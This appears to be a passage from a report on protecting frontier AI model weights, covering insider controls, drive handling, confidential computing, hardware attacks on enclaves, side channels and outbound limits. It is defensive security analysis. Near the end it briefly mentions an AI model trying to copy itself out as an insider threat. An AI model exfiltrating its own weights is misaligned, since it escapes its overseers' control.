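Authorised staff can get past most of these controls, so the SL5 draft requires at least two authorised people in a Red Zone at all times. Only people with the highest clearance, SenL-5, may enter unescorted. A SenL-5 holder must accompany everyone else, including vendors, throughout the visit, and staff must log what they do. Sensitive operations on weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. The draft suggests enforcing this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

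The value of a two-person rule depends on how many people it covers. Suppose each custodian has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to help a thief, independently of the others:

| Custodians | At least one willing | At least two willing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |

Requiring two accomplices instead of one cuts the risk by a factor of about ten with 20 custodians, but by less than a third with 200. The two would still have to find each other and arrange to work together. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the pattern supports the RAND experts who wanted to limit access to the low tens of people.

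Assuming independence is optimistic here too, because a spy who has recruited one custodian can ask that person to suggest a second. NIST's general guidance, which the SL5 draft reproduces, recommends that organizations consider rotating the duties to make collusion harder. The rule can also fail without collusion, because after months of uneventful shifts the second person may approve requests without reading them, or look at a phone while a colleague changes a drive.

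Vetting is meant to reduce the chance that a custodian would be willing to carry weights out. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custody of weights (SenL-5). Staff at every level fill in a background disclosure modelled on the SF-86, the US security clearance questionnaire. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the applicant and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

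From SenL-3 up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they must also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 they must also accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

Screening assesses a person on one date, and over the next 13 months that person could fall into debt, develop a grievance or be approached by a foreign government. The draft therefore adds monitoring, which becomes more intensive at higher levels, and a team of security, legal and human resources staff. NIST's guidance says there is compelling evidence that problems at work, such as disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues, often precede some types of insider crime. It also warns that using personnel records to look for such problems can raise serious privacy concerns. Most unhappy employees do not steal, so a complaint about management would be a poor reason to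 suspend someone's access, though it might justify a closer look if the same person had also begun reading large files at night.

### Erasing retired drives

A drive that stores model weights still holds a copy after its owner takes it out of service. The usual US guidance on sanitizing such drives is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88). NIST published the current version, Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), on 26 September 2025 to replace the 2014 version.

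The guidelines divide sanitisation into three grades. As Cyber Compliance Watch summarises them, "clear" overwrites the storage that a user can reach and protects against casual recovery. "Purge" uses stronger techniques, including destruction of the encryption key, to defeat laboratory attacks. "Destroy" makes the drive itself unusable, for instance by shredding or burning it. Each of the common methods has its own weakness:

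| Method | What it does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Writes new data over the old | Can miss spare areas of a solid-state drive; impossible if the drive no longer responds |
| Destroying the key | Leaves only encrypted data on the drive | A copy of the key survives, or some of the data was never encrypted |
| Shredding | Breaks the drive into pieces | The drive never reaches the shredder, or a memory chip survives in one of the pieces |

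Destroying the key is by far the fastest method because it takes moments, whatever the size of the file. It also works on a broken drive if the key was stored somewhere else. Overwriting a full 2 TB drive at 1 GB/s takes 33 minutes. At that rate, overwriting the 480 TB of checkpoints from the 60-day training run in the previous section would take more than five days, though staff could overwrite many drives at once.

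The method works only if the owner can find every copy of the key. If the owner has split the key so that any three of five shares can rebuild it, they must destroy at least three shares and make sure that no complete copy remains in a backup of the key system. Each drive should also have its own key, because destroying a key shared by a whole rack to retire one drive would erase the others.

NIST (2025) says that Revision 2 gives fuller guidance on destroying keys and clarifies when relying on externally managed keys may be acceptable. This matters for weights because keeping the key in another building protects the weights on a stolen server, but also puts the key beyond the direct control of whoever is erasing the drive.

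The revision also replaced its detailed instructions for the other techniques with references to IEEE 2883 (an industry standard for sanitising storage), US National Security Agency specifications, or another standard that the reader's organisation has approved. A supplier's promise to follow SP 800-88 therefore no longer identifies the method. The owner should ask which technique the supplier uses and how it checks the result.

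The sensible way to dispose of a drive that has held frontier weights is to destroy its encryption key and then shred the drive on site while two people watch. The drive's resale value is trivial compared with the value of the weights. Drives under warranty, which the manufacturer may expect back, and drives in a cloud partner's building are harder cases. The owner needs to settle in the contract how both will be handled, before a drive fails.

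### Carrying weights between enclaves

The SL5 draft limits how fast data can leave an enclave over the network, so it requires large transfers between enclaves to go by encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit low enough that sending out the weights would take impractically long, even if nobody noticed the attempt. The same limit would slow a legitimate transfer of a 2 TB model, and raising it to speed up that transfer would also let a thief send the weights out faster. Drives are also harder to attack from a distance. An attacker on another continent can try to exploit a fast network link at any hour, but to steal a drive, someone has to be in the right place during a particular journey.

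The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" on these transfers but doesn't specify them. None of its 43 controls comes from the media protection family of NIST's general catalogue, which contains 20 controls and enhancements according to *Media Protection (MP)* from FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme. The full version of the SL5 Standard may include these controls through its baselines. Until then, a laboratory can start from NIST's control on media transport, which Open Security Architecture reproduces. The control restricts transport to authorised people and calls for records of each journey. An enhancement adds an identified custodian whenever the media are outside a controlled area.

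Whoever carries the drive should never have the key, so that a dishonest courier can delay a transfer but can't read the weights. The sending enclave can create a new key for each journey and send it by a separate route only after two people at the other end have checked the seal and serial number. If the drive doesn't arrive, the owner destroys the key so that a thief can't read the data. The owner should also destroy the key after a successful delivery, in case someone copied the encrypted data on the way and later tries to obtain the key.

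A drive can also carry malicious code into the receiving enclave. Before connecting the drive to anything that holds weights, staff there should check a digital signature on a separate machine to confirm that the contents are what the other enclave sent.

The risk of losing a drive grows with the number of journeys. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative idea, training across several sites that exchange updates once a day by physical media. Suppose two sites each send the other a drive every day for 60 days. If each of the 120 journeys has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in loss or theft, the chance that at least one drive is lost or stolen is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11 per cent. A laboratory training this way would have to plan for the loss of a drive.

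Recent cargo thefts suggest that 0.1 per cent would be optimistic for ordinary freight on some routes. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, drawing on an NBC investigation, reports that thieves have taken more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit since June 2026. Thieves took $38 million of equipment in one theft in Reno, Nevada, this year. In June, thieves took $13 million of equipment around the Mojave Desert and $10 million of server rack components bound for Texas. The stolen goods included servers and drives.

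The thieves got into the online accounts of freight companies to find out what was moving and when. In one case they apparently faked a trailer's location signal, and in a few others they rammed escort vehicles, probably with the driver's help. A laboratory shouldn't book shipment of a drive containing model weights through an ordinary freight system, or rely only on a tracker to know where the drive is.

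None of these thefts is known to have involved weights. The reports describe hardware stolen for resale, often to overseas buyers arranged in advance, and a new server on its way to a customer has no model on it. A server going back to its manufacturer for repair is more worrying because it may still contain a drive that once held a checkpoint, and a thief who wanted only the hardware could take that drive by accident.

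### Insider cases and reported break-ins

By late November 2026, no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights had become public. The known cases involve documents, code and conversations. The closest events are the Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen such weights, because a theft can go unnoticed and a company that notices one may have reasons to keep quiet.

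The clearest case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*, trial evidence showed that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The pages described the chips, network cards and software that Google uses to train and run large models. Prosecutors said that he had secretly been working with two technology companies based in China and setting up one of his own. The US Department of Justice says the maximum penalty is 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each trade secret count.

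Ding's case shows that an employee with legitimate access can take valuable material for most of a year. The whole period would fit between two of the SL5 draft's screenings, which are 13 months apart, so catching him would have depended on the limits on second jobs and the monitoring between screenings. The case is much less informative about moving a weight file, which is far larger. Even at a megabyte per page, 2,000 pages would come to 2 GB, a thousandth of the size of the example model. An alarm for unusually large transfers would probably have missed the documents but should detect a transfer of the weights.

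The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* reports a similar case, the indictment of three engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. Prosecutors allege that the engineers sent confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran. A court may still reject these allegations.

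In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using a device to intercept conversations. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) describes the complaint. On 30 September, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that only executives and their assistants could book. Prosecutors say the engineer had no authority to enter the room, and that a camera installed afterwards recorded him checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

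The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that a judge released him on a $1 million bond in November, saying there was no spy story in the case at that point. A week earlier, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the release hearing, they said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of which allegedly captured OpenAI meetings, and had found trade secret material on his computer. His lawyer said most, if not all, of the government's concerns would prove unfounded. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

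Whoever planted it, the recorder is useful evidence about controls on doors and ports. Someone got a device with a memory card into a restricted room and plugged it into a television, which a programme for disabling computer ports could easily overlook. The security team found it about two days after prosecutors think it was installed. A thief would need far less time than that to copy a model, though two days may be a good result for finding a hidden microphone. The room was an office and had no camera at the time, so we can't judge from this case how well OpenAI guards the machines that hold its weights.

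Some former employees said the discovery didn't surprise them. In a Reuters story that The Indian Express published, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that staff had been warning its leaders about lax security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. They said that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three people said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools.

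OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defence against insiders, criminals and states, and now reviews those tools regularly. It said the main repository contains only some of its code and none of the weights, and that separate repositories with strict controls hold much of its most sensitive work. One source said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the complaints are mostly about know-how, and a company can share its code widely and still guard its weights well. The sources are anonymous, and some of what they describe may have changed since they saw it. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's statement about where its weights are, and a company that was slow to act on one set of warnings may have been slow elsewhere.

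Outsiders have also broken into AI companies. According to the same story, a hacker took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an AI model from Anthropic to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the main repository. In October, another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contact information and basic user records. None of these reports mentions a theft of weights, but they make it harder to assume that an attacker needs an employee's help to get inside.

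### Tracing one drive from purchase to destruction

A reviewer can test many of these controls at once by tracing the custody of a single drive from purchase to destruction. The reviewer should pick the serial number from a supplier's invoice, because a drive that nobody recorded won't appear in the company's own register. The drive should have held weights, and the company should say it has been destroyed, so that the reviewer can check every stage.

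| Stage | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Invoice, delivery record and first entry in the register | Days pass between delivery and registration |
| First use | The server it went into, who installed it, and when encryption began | Someone wrote data to it before turning on encryption |
| Service | Results of each count, and a log of large reads by people | The register and the rack disagree |
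| Transport | Names, times and seal numbers for every handover | Nobody had signed for the drive for part of a journey |
| Repair | Proof that the drive stayed on site or that its key did | The manufacturer kept it under warranty |
| Retirement | Record of the key's destruction, including backups and shares | Enough shares survive to rebuild the key |
| Destruction | Serial number, method, date and two witnesses | A certificate covers "one pallet of drives" |

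The reviewer should read the records and speak to the people named in them. If two witnesses signed for the shredding, each should be able to say where it took place, and the entry logs should show that both were there.

A single unexplained gap in the records shows that a drive could have gone missing without anyone noticing. Finding no gap proves much less, because the reviewer may have checked too few drives. If 5 per cent of a company's drives have a gap in their records, a reviewer who traces one at random has only a 5 per cent chance of finding a gap. The reviewer would need to trace 59 drives to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap.

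## Protecting weights inside running machines

Encryption protects a stored file only until someone uses it. An accelerator does arithmetic on the actual numbers, so the weights must be in plaintext (unencrypted) in its memory while the model runs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's protections. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist but are far too slow for large models.

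A server that handles customer requests may keep the weights in memory for weeks. On an ordinary machine, malicious code with administrator rights can read that memory, and so can an administrator, who in a rented data centre works for another company.

Confidential computing is meant to keep such people out. The processor sets aside a protected area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read. Chip makers call this area a trusted execution environment, and researchers often call it an enclave, though it is unrelated to the SL5 draft's weight enclaves. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version for GPUs in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it in the next generation, Blackwell.

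### A confidential-computing session

NVIDIA's white paper on the feature, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describes how a session starts and ends. With the owner's key service added, a session that loads a model's weights goes like this:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU. Nobody can change it afterwards.
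2. When the GPU starts, it checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, and refuses to run anything else.
3. The server's main processor (CPU) starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software whose memory the CPU encrypts. Intel's version of this feature is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.
4. The NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a session key, which they use to encrypt what they send each other.
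5. The CPU and GPU each produce an attestation report, a signed statement of which chip this is, what code it has loaded and how it is configured.
6. The owner's key service compares the reports with a list of approved hardware and software. If everything matches, it sends the virtual machine the key to the weights.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.
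8. When the work is finished, the GPU clears its state and the machine destroys the session keys.

Attestation lets the owner check a machine in someone else's building without taking the operator's word for it. The owner still has to trust the manufacturer's signature and keep the list of approved software short. If the list includes a program that can write the weights to a file, the weights can leak even when the attestation report is genuine.

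A 256-bit key for decrypting the weights is only 32 bytes long, far smaller than the weights themselves, and anyone who already has a copy of the encrypted file needs only that key to read them. The key service therefore needs at least as much protection as the servers.

NVIDIA's confidential mode also limits the server's management processor to reading basic information about the GPU's health. It disables a debugging port that engineers normally use to look inside the chip, and it turns off the performance counters, which someone could use to work out what the chip is doing.

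Slowdown is becoming a weaker reason to leave the feature off. NVIDIA reports minimal slowdown with it turned on for Blackwell GPUs running Qwen 3.5, an openly published language model. NVIDIA took this measurement itself, and it covers answering requests but not training.

### When one model needs several servers

At 16 bits per weight, the example model takes up 2 TB, which is too large for one protected area on older hardware. The type of H100 that Gu and colleagues tested has 80 GB of memory, so the weights need at least 25 of them. According to NVIDIA's white paper, one confidential virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs, which gives 640 GB. The model would therefore need four servers, each with its own virtual machine, and the owner would have to attest all four and encrypt the traffic between them. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 0.5 TB and would fit in one server with 140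 GB to spare.

Inside a server, NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, carries intermediate results when a model answers requests and can carry the weights during training. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper leaves this traffic unencrypted when eight GPUs share a virtual machine, but Blackwell encrypts it. An owner who relies on Hopper servers for confidential computing should assume that weights may travel in plaintext inside the case.

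NVIDIA describes its newer Vera Rubin platform as the first with a trusted execution environment covering a whole rack. The flagship system joins 72 GPUs, which would hold 5.76 TB even at 80 GB each, so the example model would fit comfortably inside one boundary. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises speeds close to those without encryption. An owner should ask for independent tests before relying on these claims, because the boundary would contain many more chips and links that all have to work as described.

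Even the older products are hard for outsiders to check. Gu and colleagues had to infer what several of the H100's internal processors do, because NVIDIA has published few specifications and most of the relevant firmware is closed. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA. They tested a single GPU because their machine didn't support confidential computing across several, so their results provide little evidence about how a model as large as the one in the example would fare.

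### What the SL5 Standard asks of accelerators

The SL5 draft assumes that an attacker may already control the server. Its *Security Architecture Overview* requires accelerators that protect the weights even then, and even if someone intercepts traffic between chips or physically attacks the hardware. The table compares its main requirements with NVIDIA's products.

| Requirement | Purpose | Gap in current products |
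|---|---|---|
| Own root of trust, with a built-in identity and secure key storage | To prove which chip and firmware will hold the weights | The GPU has its own identity, but confidential mode also needs a protected CPU |
| Memory that the host can't read, under the accelerator's control | To keep out an administrator or malicious code on the server | On Blackwell, isolation depends on the CPU's protected environment |
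| Encrypted links between accelerators | To stop someone from reading the traffic between chips | Hopper's NVLink traffic is unencrypted; Blackwell's is encrypted |
| Tamper protection for the compute cores and memory | To detect or resist a physical attack where the weights are in plaintext | Vendors exclude some or all physical attacks |
| Signed code only | To stop unapproved programs from reading the weights | On Blackwell, code verification depends on the CPU; approved operations can still be combined to cause a leak |

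The draft requires an accelerator to block the host's access to memory before decrypting incoming data, and to finish encrypting its output before restoring that access. If the host could control this access, an attacker who took over the server could turn the protection off.

Even when an accelerator runs only signed code, an attacker may be able to move data out by running approved operations in an order that nobody intended. The draft suggests that the accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved sequence, or that the developer could package them into larger units tested as a whole. *Security Architecture Overview* mentions Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that checks the sequence and does not require the owner to trust the CPU. The draft leaves open whether either defence will work for real training and research workloads.

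NVIDIA's threat model, its statement of which attacks its product is supposed to withstand, includes "basic physical attacks" and excludes "sophisticated" ones. The draft's claim that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks is therefore a little too sweeping. Gu and colleagues give opening the chip's package to probe its memory as an example of a sophisticated attack, which they consider technically difficult and likely to ruin the chip. The excluded attacks still matter most at SL5, because a leading state can afford to ruin many chips while it learns.

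NVIDIA's white paper, revised in August 2025, sets a goal that devices placed on connections such as the one to the CPU's memory should not be able to leak data. But the CPU makers are responsible for protecting that memory, and their security promises exclude physical attacks on it. In October 2025, researchers showed that this gap was a problem in practice.

The draft urges laboratories to approach vendors before a chip's architecture is decided. Anyone buying accelerators today can't close most of the gaps in the table and has to compensate with guards, locked racks and inspections.

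### Physical attacks on processor enclaves

In 2025, two groups of academic researchers published three physical attacks on the protected environments of server CPUs. All three required access to the inside of a server. The table includes SGX, an Intel feature that protects parts of a program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Products | What it gave the researchers | Vendors' response |
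|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Secrets from protected memory, including attestation keys | Intel called it out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors; AMD SEV | On Intel, the ability to read and change protected memory | Both called it out of scope; Intel recommended a feature on newer processors that offers some protection |
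| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD | Intel called it out of scope; AMD planned no mitigation |

Intel said it would not list the first two attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because its server memory encryption was never meant to protect fully against someone with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the third attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigation.

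The three attacks matter for weights, even though none of them reads weights from a GPU's own memory, because a confidential-computing session begins on the CPU. The weights and their key both pass through the CPU's protected memory, and the key service relies on attestation reports to decide whether to release the key. An attacker who can forge a report can therefore request the key from an unprotected machine.

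*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) came close to demonstrating this. The researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that passed every check as genuine and fully updated. With the key, they could sign false reports on any computer. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different machine as their own and ran GPU workloads, including the front end of a language model, without any of the promised protection.

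An attacker could buy a server of the same type as the owner's, take it apart to extract its attestation key, and use that key to sign the false reports. The attacker could take as long as necessary, and the owner's guards would have no chance to notice. If a key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, its security therefore depends on every such processor in the world, including those that attackers own.

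The owner can fix this weakness by keeping a list of trusted machines. Chuang and colleagues recommend that it identify individual CPUs known to be in physically secure places, and report that some operators are already introducing such lists or checks on a machine's location. A laboratory with its own data centre can start from its server inventory. It should also list its GPUs and record which server each belongs to. Any scheme that ties weights to approved hardware, such as the Weight Custody Manifest, needs the same precaution.

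These attacks are also a reason to reconsider the lowest score, which RAND's experts gave amateurs, lone professionals and crime syndicates for extracting secrets from tamper-resistant chips. Chuang and colleagues say their attack costs under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work, and that hobbyists could carry it out. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says that attack costs under €50. Both amounts are within the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker.

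The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers attacked the memory next to the processor and didn't have to break into the chip. They were also specialists with plenty of time on machines they controlled, and in TEE.fail they could change the operating system too. A cleaner with ten minutes alone in a server room would find the attack much harder. But money is no longer much of an obstacle, and an owner should plan for a criminal group or a skilled insider to manage such an attack if they can get enough time alone with the server.

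Existing processors are unlikely to be fixed. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates can't fix Battering RAM, and Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of current CPUs with an update. The weakness comes from Intel's choice to protect more memory on servers. Its earlier protection for personal computers resisted this type of attack but could cover only 512 MB, while the server version covers up to 1 TB with less resistance.

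*TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for having organisations vouch for their own machines, says a fix would require changes to the encryption hardware inside the CPU. It also notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected, because an attacker has to install something in the server.

Guards don't stop every attack on attestation. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported using software alone to extract a root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. Owners should consider removing Milan servers from their approved lists, since an attestation report from one no longer proves much about what it is running.

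The vendors' position is reasonable if the company that owns the weights also guards the building, because the chip blocks malicious software and the guards stop anyone who might tamper with the hardware. It makes less sense when the weights sit in a partner's data centre, because the developer probably chose confidential computing to avoid having to trust the partner's staff. Attestation then reduces the number of people who could steal the weights, but the partner's technicians still could. The contract should specify who may open a server, and the developer should be able to check that the partner complies.

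### Leakage through emissions and power use

A chip can also leak information without anyone opening the server. Its circuits draw varying amounts of current as they work, which changes the chip's power use and the electromagnetic field around it. Someone who records either may be able to work out what the chip was doing. Security engineers call this kind of leak a side channel.

The architecture is easier to learn this way than the weights. Each layer takes a characteristic amount of calculation and data movement, so the number and size of the layers can show up as a pattern over time. To recover the weights, an eavesdropper has to find the value of every number in those layers. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) names the model's architecture as an example of the sensitive information that accelerators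 can expose.

The table shows how different the two tasks are. It gives the shortest possible time to collect each secret at two invented leak rates, assuming that a description of the architecture takes up 2 KB and that every bit the eavesdropper receives is useful.

| Secret | Size | At 1,000 bits per second | At 1 million bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.3 seconds | Under a millisecond |
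| Architecture | 2 KB | 16 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Example model, 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 127 years | 46 days |
| Example model, 16 bits | 2 TB | 507 years | 185 days |

Real recordings are noisy, and a data-centre accelerator does thousands of calculations at once, which blurs the signal from any one of them. But a model uses the same weights again and again, so an eavesdropper can average many recordings. The table doesn't show how likely any of this is, but it does suggest which secrets to shield first. Encryption keys are the most urgent, because a tiny leak is enough to reveal a key, and that key may decrypt the whole file.

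The experiments so far are weak evidence about frontier models. Most published demonstrations of recovering weights from emissions used small networks on embedded devices, with far fewer than a trillion parameters. Researchers have recovered the architecture of larger networks, such as image classifiers running on ordinary GPUs, but these are also much smaller than the example model. Nobody appears to have publicly recovered the weights of a frontier-scale model from a data centre's emissions.

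Gu and colleagues cite earlier studies that reconstructed models by reading the traffic on a computer's internal connections. This is a different kind of leak because the eavesdropper sees the data itself, and encrypting the connections makes the attack much harder. They also cite work on electromagnetic side channels in NVIDIA GPUs, and note that attacks on GPU hardware usually assume the attacker already has direct access to the GPU. Someone without that access, such as a stranger in the car park, has a much harder task.

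An eavesdropper who learns the architecture still doesn't have the model, though the information could help a rival or make stolen weights easier to use. A company concerned about criminals would be sensible to spend its money on securing doors, drives and accounts first. A company preparing for SL5 can't dismiss emissions so easily, because RAND's top class of attacker is supposed to be years ahead of public research.

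### TEMPEST measures and shielded racks

Governments have worried for decades about emissions from equipment that handles secrets. TEMPEST is the US government's name for both the problem and the measures against it. The SL5 draft's chapter on buildings, *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, applies these measures to its hardened Red Zones.

The main measure is a conductive barrier in the walls, floor and ceiling that weakens radio signals on their way out. A reduction of 60 decibels leaves a millionth of the signal's power, and 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth. An eavesdropper outside then has to pick out a much fainter signal from the background noise.

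Signals can also travel along wires. Someone with access to electrical wiring elsewhere in the building might see the chips' changing power demand, so the draft requires equipment that smooths the power supply. It bans windows except those that safety codes require, which must be shielded and impossible to open. Pipes, cables and air ducts must not leave gaps in the barrier.

For the machines that process the most sensitive weights, the draft adds shielded racks built to NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification for shielded enclosures. A shielded rack keeps the signal weak even inside the room, where a visitor or a hidden recorder might be. It also gives some protection if a contractor damages the barrier in the wall. It may also help against an electromagnetic pulse, but that requires separate tests.

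Shielding a rack full of accelerators is harder than shielding a filing room. The rack needs a lot of power and cooling, and signals can leak through every cable, pipe and vent, as well as the door, which technicians have to open to replace failed parts. The draft leaves open how much a rack must weaken the signal, whether the full NSA specification is necessary, and which TEMPEST category a Red Zone belongs to.

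FAI found that current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions, except for classified work. An owner who rents space in an ordinary certified data centre should assume it lacks them unless the operator can show test results. Those results should come from the finished room with its equipment running, because a shield that worked when the room was empty may leak after an electrician drills through it.

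The draft requires hardened, alarmed conduits for all traffic that leaves a Red Zone from a weight enclave, including over cables between buildings, even when the traffic is encrypted. US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets require such conduits only for unencrypted traffic. The conduits protect the weights if the encryption turns out to have a flaw.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should begin by asking where the weights are in plaintext. A running model must have them in plaintext somewhere, so "everything is encrypted" can't be the right answer. Engineers should be able to trace the weights from the drive to the accelerator on a diagram and mark every place where the weights or their key can be read. For each place, the reviewer should ask who can touch that part and whether anyone would notice if they tampered with it.

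| Place | What is readable there | Who can touch it | How tampering might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key service | The key to the weights | Key administrators | Logs of every key released, kept by someone else |
| CPU memory | Weights and key, inside the virtual machine | Anyone who can open the server | An alarm on the case, or an inspection |
| CPU–GPU connection | Nothing, if encryption is on | Anyone who can open the server | Altered data fails its integrity check; passive reading leaves no such sign |
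| GPU–GPU connections | Nothing on Blackwell in confidential mode; traffic on Hopper | Anyone who can open the server | An alarm on the case, or an inspection |
| Accelerator memory | Weights | Someone able to open the chip's package | The chip may fail |

More people can usually open a server than have accounts on it. They may include the data centre's technicians, the manufacturer's repair staff, and anyone who handled the machine before it arrived. The draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and at intervals afterwards, with methods such as X-ray imaging and electrical tests. The reviewer can ask to see the result for one server and what the inspector compared it with, because an extra part is easy to miss without a photograph or scan of a clean machine.

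A failed accelerator also deserves attention, because faults are so common that a chip disabled by tampering could look like any other failed chip. Staff should record who last worked on the machine, and examine the chip if it failed after an unexplained visit.

The reviewer will learn more from two harmless tests than from the diagram. In the first, an authorised technician opens a server that holds no weights, without warning the guards, and the reviewer times how long it takes someone to ask why. In the second, the reviewer sends the key service a valid attestation report from a genuine machine that isn't on the approved list. If the service releases a test key, it would probably do the same for an attacker who had bought a server of the same type.

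## Limiting what malicious code can send out

A remote attacker can steal weights without physical access by running malicious code on a server that can read them and send them over the network. A defender should assume that such code is already running and ask what still prevents the weights from leaving. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) makes the same assumption. In its scenario, the attacker controls a server that holds unencrypted weights, has nobody in the building, and must send all the weights out over the network before the owner notices.

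Once malicious code is inside, the main protection is a limit on outbound data. The limit works because weights are much larger than most of what a model's users need to receive, and defenders don't need to know how the attacker got in. Keeping malicious code out still matters because it leaves fewer attacks for the limit to stop.

### Ways in and the controls that answer them

| Way in | Main controls | What can still go wrong |
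|---|---|---|
| Flaws in server software | Remove unnecessary programs; run only approved code | An approved program has a flaw |
| Software suppliers and build systems | Signed code; checks on where each component came from | Someone adds malicious code before the signing |
| Firmware, including management controllers | Manufacturer-signed firmware, checked at every start; a separate management network | Genuine firmware has a flaw |
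| Hardware suppliers | Approved manufacturers; inspection on arrival | Someone alters the chip during manufacture |
| Staff devices and accounts | Company-managed devices only; hardware security keys; short sessions | An authorised person acts in bad faith |

A signature shows who approved a piece of code but doesn't show that the code is harmless, so the SL5 draft also requires testing. Anthropic says in its 2025 report on its ASL-3 measures that it requires signed changes and extra reviews in its most sensitive code repositories, and checks signatures when it builds software. Its staff computers run only approved programs, which Anthropic says blocks "less sophisticated malware".

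Firmware needs special care because the other protections depend on it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change an accelerator's firmware can turn off its memory isolation, attestation and encryption. A server's management controller is a separate problem because security software on the server may not detect what it does. Guo and Tomlinson list threats to this controller separately from threats to UEFI, the firmware that starts the operating system. The management network should have no route to the internet, and any link out of it also needs a limit on outbound traffic.

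The SL5 draft asks laboratories to rank suppliers by how critical their products are, reassess them continuously, and pass the same requirements down to subcontractors. Some of the best checks are unavailable to private companies. For example, the US Trusted Foundry programme is open only to government contractors unless the government agrees to help.

The malicious code could also be an AI model. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat, though their first draft has no controls specific to it. A limit on outbound data applies to a model as it does to any other program.

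### How long a limit delays a thief

As with copying to a drive, the time needed to send the weights out is their size divided by the permitted rate. The example model's 2 TB is 16 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), sending them takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The last column of the table shows a copy 16 times smaller. Brown and colleagues report roughly this reduction for a small model, with little loss of quality.

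| Permitted rate | 2 TB (16 bits) | 0.5 TB (4 bits) | 125 GB (16 times smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes | 17 minutes |

Data centre links often run much faster than 1 Gbit/s, so without a limit on outbound traffic, malicious code could send out the weights before anyone reads an alert.

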